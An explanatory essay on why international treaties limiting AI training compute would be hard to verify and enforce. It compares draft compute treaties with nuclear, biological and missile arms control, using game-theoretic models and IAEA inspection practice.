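# Why treaties limiting AI computing power are hard to enforce, compared with bioweapon and nuclear treaties

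## Compute limits and the older weapons treaties

A compute treaty is an international agreement that would limit advanced AI by limiting compute, meaning the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, or the hardware that supplies it. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026. Researchers have published drafts since 2023, mostly because they fear that a company or government will build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. The drafts borrow a good deal from the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, so the record of those treaties is the obvious evidence on whether states would accept such limits and keep to them.

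### How developers train a model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. Training starts with random values. The model is given a passage of text and predicts the next word fragment, or token. An algorithm then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each parameter would have improved the prediction, and adjusts each one a little in the better direction. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well and has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then usually add post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

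All of this is ordinary arithmetic in enormous quantities. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a common rule of thumb puts training at about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a 3 with 24 zeros after it. (FLOP measures the total work in a training run. The speed of hardware is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the drafts set limits on both.)

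No single processor can do that much work in a useful time. The standard yardstick is the H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, under assumptions that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls realistic but optimistic. At that rate, it would need about a century for the DeepSeek run. A thousand of them would need five or six weeks, but they would have to exchange partial results constantly, so developers normally put the chips in one data centre with very fast cables between them. That requirement is loosening. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind research that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with comparable results.

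### Why the drafts limit chips

A treaty would ideally limit AI capabilities directly, since people worry about what the systems can do. But according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Scher and colleagues work, developers only learn what a model can do after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. Developers can, however, estimate the FLOP in a training run before starting it.

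The other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, are also hard to control because anyone can copy them. But chips cost about $30,000 each in 2025, a frontier model takes thousands of them, and a handful of firms make nearly all of them, so inspectors could in principle count them as they leave the factory.

Compute is still only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in a comparable way. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, and MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. Even at the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. On the same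 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own.

There are two ways to respond, and neither is attractive. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the compute threshold (the amount above which the treaty forbids an activity or requires monitoring) as algorithms improve. This keeps the rule up to date, but each reduction brings smaller and more numerous clusters under the treaty. Scher and colleagues would try to keep the threshold from becoming outdated by banning research into more efficient training, which means policing ideas as well as hardware.

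### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arguments about whether a treaty is "enforceable" often conflate monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is collecting information about what a state is doing, such as satellite photographs of cooling equipment beside a new building or an inspector's reading of a power meter. Verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping its commitments. Enforcement is whatever other parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation.

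Al Ramiah and colleagues use taxes to explain verification and enforcement. An audit is a form of verification. Enforcement can come before the offence, as when an employer withholds payroll tax, or after it, as when the tax office collects arrears. For compute, a chip that shuts down once it has used up its permitted FLOP would be the equivalent of withholding, and a regulator seizing smuggled chips would be the equivalent of collecting arrears.

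Detection and enforcement can fail separately, so it matters which one a piece of evidence is about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether a treaty organisation could find hidden chips, track new ones and monitor those it knows about. It does not cover what other states would do after a violation is detected. Even if the organisation could do all three tasks well, states might not dare to enforce the treaty.

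### What the older treaties require

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, may keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, these members keep the right to civilian nuclear power, which the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes as compensation for going without the weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel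 never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which joined and then left.

Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals in separate agreements, mostly by capping the number of weapons. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers in 1972. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of intermediate-range missiles. START I, from 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so each had to retire more than 4,000 warheads. New START, from 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026.

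Negotiators fitted the limits on nuclear testing to what they could check. The 1963 test ban exempted underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins for hostile use. It requires any member that had such weapons to destroy them or turn them to peaceful purposes. The same rules apply to every member and allow no biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. Whether work is lawful depends mainly on its purpose, since the same bacterial culture can serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Technology with both civilian and military uses is usually called dual use.

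"Nuclear ban" is a loose phrase, because the treaties that the nuclear powers have joined only settle who may have the weapons, how many, and how they may test them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits the weapons outright. The NPT mainly restricted states without the bomb and required rather little of the five that had it, whereas a compute treaty would mainly restrict the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI. START I is a closer precedent because two rivals cut their own forces, but each kept enough warheads to destroy the other. The biological convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both required great powers to give up an entire category of weapon.

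### The fullest draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published the most complete treaty text in November 2025. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as well as further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed when the treaty took effect. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The government would report the run in advance, with all the code and data, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve it in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission, and the treaty organisation could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

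A state could evade these limits by running chips in secret, so much of the draft is about hardware. It applies to any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100 chips, measured in "H100-equivalents" so that inspectors can compare different chips. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, register them and gather them in facilities declared to the inspectors. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their clusters, but might have to move small ones into a bigger facility and use them remotely. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors inside. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and countries outside the treaty could not normally buy any.

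The figure of 16 is based on how long the chips would take to reach the compute thresholds. Running at 10^15 FLOP per second each, 16 chips would enter the monitored range, at 10^22 FLOP, in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the forbidden range, at 10^24. Someone with a lawful, unregistered cluster could therefore cross the first threshold fairly easily, but not the second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also leave hobbyists unaffected. Such small clusters would still be hard to find, and MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The organisation chose its numbers mainly for safety and gave less weight to ease of monitoring.

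An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. The draft doesn't specify how that would work if the project belonged to one of the two countries with a veto.

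Most of these provisions have precedents in older treaties. Inspected civilian use comes from the NPT, and numerical ceilings come from the US-Soviet agreements. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows only that states have managed something similar before, not that it would work here. Their treaty looks harder to enforce than the NPT partly because they hold it to a much higher standard. The NPT has survived four additional nuclear states, but they argue that a breakout to superintelligence, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability before others can respond, must not happen even once.

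Other proposals draw the line elsewhere. Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*, want to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay whose current version dates from 2025, proposes caps both on total compute and on the speed at which a model runs. In Aguirre's worked example the United States pauses the largest training runs first and then negotiates with China and the other chip-making countries over an agency like the IAEA. Koopmanschap and Barten have collected the numbers:

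| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Rules on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
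| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the second row's 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

The strictest proposed limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest, which makes a large practical difference to enforcement. At the speed assumed above, a thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, while a hundred thousand take nearly four months to reach 10^27. Inspectors enforcing the looser limit would be looking for some of the largest data centres in the world, but the stricter limit would require them to find installations a hundredth of that size or less. The stricter limit would also have an immediate effect, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. They compare their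 ceiling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Existing law is far more permissive. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 to models above 10^26, but neither forbids training them.

Nobody knows where to set the limit, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Miotti has changed position considerably since drafting *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which put the ban at 10^24.

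### Three claims about why AI is harder

There are three common reasons for thinking that a compute treaty would be harder to agree, verify and enforce than the older ones.

One argument is that computing is harder to monitor than biological or nuclear weapons. Firms make millions of AI chips a year, the chips are easy to carry, and most of them do ordinary commercial work. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide, while a bioweapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory. Whether computing is harder to monitor probably depends on the size of the cluster that inspectors need to find and on which older treaty is used for comparison.

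Another common argument is that AI offers a larger advantage than older weapons do. If superintelligence gave its owner a lead so large and lasting that rivals could no longer catch up or resist, a single successful violation might be worth almost any risk. No nuclear arsenal offers that today, since other states can retaliate. But Scher and colleagues want a treaty because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including its builders. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to cheat, so how tempting cheating is depends on what leaders believe as well as on what the technology can do.

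The remaining claim is that states had weaker reasons to cheat on nuclear and bioweapon treaties than they would have to cheat on compute limits. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few dozen more would hardly have changed the balance. Many military planners also doubted that biological weapons were very useful in battle. Yet four states outside the recognised five built nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret bioweapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned it.

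## Theory: when rivals accept limits and when they cheat

A simple inequality connects the three claims. Suppose a government that cheats on a treaty gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does, and the chance of detection is p. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G and the expected loss is p × L. The loss is larger than the gain when p > G/(G + L), so above that chance of detection the government does better, on average, by not cheating.

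The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends heavily on G, as a hypothetical example shows. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the government complies as long as the chance of detection is above 20%, which fairly mediocre inspectors could achieve. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is still 40, the chance of detection has to be above 96%. Other states would have to raise the penalty to 4,000 to bring the threshold back down to 20%, and it isn't obvious that they could threaten a great power with anything so severe.

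The inequality also assumes that punishment always follows detection. Suppose other states act on only half of the violations they detect, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain. With a gain of 10, inspectors would then need to catch 40% of violations to deter cheating. With a gain of 1,000, even catching every violation would not deter it. So if AI offers a much larger advantage than older weapons, a compute treaty might fail because of gaps in monitoring and enforcement that a nuclear treaty could survive.

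### Time to respond

Detection deters cheating only if the time other states need to detect a violation and act on it is shorter than the time the cheater needs to complete the breakout. If inspectors find a hidden 120-day training run on day 60, and governments then spend 90 days agreeing on what to do, the model is finished a month before anyone acts, and its owners can copy it (again, the numbers are invented). Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, writes that detection at that stage "provides information, not a warning".

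Inspectors often get extra months or years to notice cheating before the training run starts, because the cheater has to divert chips and build somewhere to house them. A government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors from a registered data centre and using the chips already inside. At the speed assumed earlier, a hundred thousand H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in under three hours. That much computing is probably far short of what superintelligence would need, and the loosest proposed limit would still take months to reach. But everyone would know about the violation at once, so the outcome would depend on how fast they could respond.

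### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why rivals usually don't agree to all the inspections that detection requires, even though detection is so valuable. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both be better off with a deal that limits it. Fear of cheating doesn't account for the rarity of such deals, because a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

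Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each round, the watching state either starts a costly conflict, meaning a war or an arms race, or offers a settlement. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It can then spend k on a secret weapons effort, which succeeds in that round with probability λ. The watching state detects the effort with probability τ, which is higher if inspectors are present. A deal without inspectors is possible if

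δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting. W is what the cheater can expect once it has the weapon, V is what it can expect if caught and punished, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is what the cheater could forfeit, weighted by the chance that its cheating comes to light. Cheating comes to light if the watching state detects the effort or if the effort succeeds, because a state with a new weapon has strong reason to reveal it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. This is a more careful form of the earlier inequality, except that nobody can set the penalty at will, because it depends on how much the deal was worth.

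If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the two sides don't need inspectors. If not, the deal needs inspectors, but they must not learn so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep to the agreement. No deal is possible if reassuring the watching state takes more access than the inspected state can safely grant.

One result looks like good news for a compute treaty. If inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible in this model, however tempting the weapon. With good enough inspections, the watching state learns of any cheating at once and can respond as it would have without a treaty. It therefore loses nothing by signing, and both sides save money until any cheating occurs. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

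I would be misleading to carry this result straight over to AI, for two reasons.

The proof requires rounds short enough that a secret effort is unlikely to succeed before the watching state can react. A government that could convert a registered data centre within days would break that assumption. The model also assumes that arming is pure waste, whereas training AI models earns money. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar problem in a footnote about the 1920s and 1930s. The powers could have made limits on armies and air forces much easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, but that would have meant giving up civilian cars and lorries. A compute treaty would also mean giving up civilian benefits, and their model does not cover such deals.

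Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. The first concerned disarming Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, and it had reason to fear them even with little to hide. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In captured recordings, senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

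Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without the help of inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

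The Cold War case includes two rounds of talks on the INF Treaty. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any place and time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators agreed to give inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

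I find the INF comparison the most persuasive of these, because the countries and the missiles stayed the same while the inspection procedures changed.

 

Even there, much else had changed, including the Soviet leadership. The three settings are important, since they account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose them, and it is hard to judge how severe a trade-off was without being influenced by whether the talks failed.

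### Where compute fits among dual-use technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert civilian equipment. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the wider military. When integration is high, inspectors who come to check one thing can learn about many others.

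Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies on both properties, some of them in more than one period, and compared the scores with the history of negotiations. A few of their placements:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, at first without inspectors | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections |
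| **Many uses** | Warships: limits that states checked with their own intelligence | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: no verified limits |

The military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as missiles and space rockets did. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched its satellites and its nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, so Washington stopped asking for inspections and the two sides signed SALT I. Both this change and better reconnaissance satellites probably helped. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered independently and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that focuses on the physical differences.

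Nuclear technology is a more encouraging precedent for compute than missiles are. States accepted nuclear inspectors even though a civilian enrichment plant can make material for a bomb, because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Biotechnology also has both civilian and military uses, but it is used throughout medicine, farming and industry. Vaynman and Volpe place it in the "dead zone", where inspectors would need to see a lot and could do a lot of damage. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for their theory because states did sign it. They count it as support because it has no working verification, but that reading makes the theory rather hard to refute.

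Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". But they are considering limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to examine the software itself. A ban on every training run above a certain size would not require inspectors to separate military from civilian runs. Like the hypothetical ban on mechanised vehicles, it would make monitoring easier by giving up civilian benefits. Their data set does not settle whether such a ban could work, because it leaves out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the excluded technologies would score as indistinguishable and highly integrated, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them.

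An inspector under a compute treaty would have to distinguish a forbidden run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a missile field, though a small cluster is not, and the appearance of either reveals little about what the chips are calculating. Compute therefore seems about as hard to interpret as biotechnology and at least as integrated, but easier to find when the cluster is large. Daley likewise places compute between missiles and biotechnology.

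Technology changes too slowly to explain why rivals sign in one year and not in another. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic uncertainty, caused by a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to an agreement. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge with a lightly monitored treaty, while those that had expected each other to cheat may take a calculated risk but want intensive verification. The second INF round fits the latter pattern, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the year it began. If Washington and Beijing expect deception from each other, they would probably ask for intensive verification of compute too when a political opening came, and the technical means would need to be ready by then.

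### Races that endanger the winner

The argument so far has assumed that the new weapon benefits whoever gets it. Advanced AI might also destroy its owner, which would change the payoffs. In an example with invented payoffs, two states can each race or pause. If both pause, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3 each, although both would get 6 if they paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

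If any race also has a probability d of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone, racing alone is worth 10 × (1 − d), which is less than 6 once d is above 40%. Each state would then rather pause as long as the other does, but would still race if the other raced. This is a trust dilemma, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and Young, with arguing that the AI race is one. A treaty is easier to make work in a trust dilemma because it only has to reassure each side about the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to overcome the temptation to cheat even when the other side complies.

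Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of such a race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so each has a reason to choose less of it, which encourages the others to do the same.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes that model as a special case. When two states know each other's capabilities and the stronger performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. With an enmity of 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance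 of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead almost guarantees victory, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also ask whether states should know each other's capabilities, which matters for monitoring. Two states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and start cutting corners. On balance, openness lowers the risk unless the race is very decisive. They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Knowledge can also start a race, as when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that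 they were narrowly behind and set off the space race. These examples show how the mechanism could work, but they are too few and too hand-picked to test it.

A state that is behind can also be dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), states choose in each period between deploying a risky technology and waiting to understand it better. A state too far behind to catch up gives up, but a hostile state that is fairly close behind will risk deploying an unsafe version. Safety research can also backfire, because a state may respond to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful version. A treaty that froze a hostile rival just behind the leader might therefore be under constant strain. *The IAEA Solution* models one remedy, in which the state that is behind forgoes a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries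 in return, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear power.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the model closest to the treaty question. The model has two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed of AI development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

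Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain one, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these boundaries, both outcomes are possible, and each firm will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. In one of their examples, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.

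They then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A cheater can use that delay to build a lead equal to the delay multiplied by (1 − g). If g is 0.5, a year's delay gives the cheater a lead worth six months of full-speed work, and the rival can never close the gap if both then race. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. With a constant risk of 0.6 and the other values from the same example, their formula gives a maximum delay of 0.09 units of time. At a risk of 0.9, the maximum is 0.61, about seven times as long. A treaty on a more dangerous technology can therefore tolerate slower inspections, which counts against the idea that higher stakes always make a treaty harder to keep.

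That conclusion depends on both sides knowing the risk and agreeing about it. No model can establish how dangerous AI is or what the governments in Washington and Beijing believe about it, and those beliefs determine which equilibrium is possible. The models also simplify in ways that matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, for example, assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and it acknowledges that the real race may involve private companies and smaller states. The models are useful for checking whether an argument is consistent and which quantities it depends on, but those quantities still have to be measured.

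### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In most of these models, better monitoring helps. Daley argues that it can also leave fewer deals that both sides would accept. Daley's example is a deal in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even summary reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records, they might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power for a war. The other side can also store the data and analyse it years later with much better AI.

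The inspected state therefore assumes the worst and restricts what it hands over. This leaves the monitoring state less certain, and domestic opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying. Daley illustrates the politics with the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismological calculation.

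Daley is right that better monitoring can do harm, but in Coe and Vaynman's model, whether it does depends on which falls more: the minimum access the monitoring state needs or the maximum the inspected state can tolerate. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the monitoring state needs access of at least 40 and the inspected state can tolerate up to 50. Better analysis lets the monitoring state learn more from each visit, so its minimum falls to 30. It also exposes more secrets per visit, so the inspected state's maximum falls too. A deal becomes easier if that maximum falls to 45, but impossible if it falls to 25.

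Monitoring technology mostly helped arms control during the Cold War. Satellites made SALT I possible, and a sensor at a missile plant helped rescue the INF Treaty. Neither required states to reveal much beyond whether they were complying. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants AI monitoring to have it too. The system should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what it has revealed. It is still unclear whether engineers can build such a system for AI chips, and Daley describes the idea as conjecture when the adversary is a state. Some of the feared spying would happen even without a treaty, since governments already collect satellite images and hiring records, so only the exposure a treaty adds counts against signing it.

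*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives some formal support to Daley's conclusion, though with a different argument. It models two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot restart. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. When the firms only partly trust each other, moderately faster detection can make things worse, because each would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. A larger improvement restores the incentive to stop.

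Daley also assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. That is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. But if the leading state thinks it could make a temporary lead permanent, it has little reason to accept monitoring, however good the monitoring is.

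## The nuclear record: inspection and punishment

Getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and designing the bomb is fairly simple by comparison. Nuclear inspectors therefore track these materials, which are rare and radioactive. Inspectors under a compute treaty would track chips in much the same way. The nuclear treaties provide more than fifty years of evidence on how well such tracking works and what happens to governments that cheat.

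### Accounting for nuclear material

A state under IAEA safeguards has to report almost every facility where it keeps nuclear material, and each operator has to account for that material. The stock at the start of a period, plus whatever arrived and minus whatever left, should equal the stock at the end. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the itemised lists used in these accounts, which give the type, form, quantity and location of all the material on a site. Inspectors compare the lists with their own counts and measurements. Small gaps are normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, so a gap alone doesn't prove that anyone has taken material.

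The IAEA also had to decide how large a gap matters and how soon it needs to find one. It measures gaps in "significant quantities", each an estimate of what a state needs for one weapon. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that bomb-makers need) in highly enriched uranium. It is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The deadlines reflect how quickly a state could turn each material into a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

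Both standards have critics. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that some experts think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the official quantities. Others point out that modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the IAEA set its deadlines.

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and the government empties eight of them to make a bomb. Inspectors who open 25 cans have a 91% chance of finding at least one empty. Raising that to 95% takes 31 cans, and 99% takes 43. The IAEA has accepted 90 to 95% for the most sensitive material. With a 90% chance of detection, a government benefits from cheating on average only if the gain is more than nine times the penalty, provided that other states impose the penalty. A more careful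 government might instead take 80 grams from every can, so inspectors also weigh and test some cans much more precisely. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has touched the material.

The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, roughly the price of 5,000 H100 chips. Accounting for chips need not be expensive either, at least when their owners have declared them.

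Until the 1990s, the IAEA had little authority to look for hidden facilities. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that 140 states have accepted, requires governments to report related sites such as centrifuge factories and lets inspectors visit them on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to take samples at almost any other location, because work with uranium leaves particles that a cloth can pick up. A government that says it cannot provide access must help the inspectors in another way, such as by letting them test nearby.

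Krawec explains that the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. For example, Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. This discrepancy was one reason the IAEA concluded that a building in the Syrian desert had "very likely" been a secret reactor.

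Israel had bombed that building several years earlier, which suggests that national intelligence agencies usually find hidden facilities before inspectors do. Baker considers the agencies' tips irreplaceable because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own. Inspectors then turn a secret and possibly biased tip into a finding that other countries will believe. A compute inspectorate would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way.

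### Counting missiles and detecting tests

SALT I relied entirely on "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites, radar and other tools that work without the other state's cooperation. Both sides promised not to interfere with them. The INF Treaty, START I and New START added site visits and detailed reports on the location of every missile and bomber that each treaty covered. Detailed reports help even if they are false, because they are easier to disprove. If Russia had declared only a national total, American inspectors would have needed to know about most of its bases to challenge it. Because Russia declared a number for each base, a visit to one base could show that its number was false.

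Warheads are harder to count than missiles, because a satellite can't see how many a missile carries. START I used counting rules, which assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile regardless of how many it carried. New START simplified these rules and had inspectors count the warheads on particular missiles, with covers over the warheads to conceal their design. The treaties capped these inspections at between 10 and 28 a year. Inspectors went only to declared facilities and left the search for hidden missiles to satellites and spies. Some provisions made that search easier, such as confining missiles to certain places or requiring crews to open roofs so that satellites could see inside.

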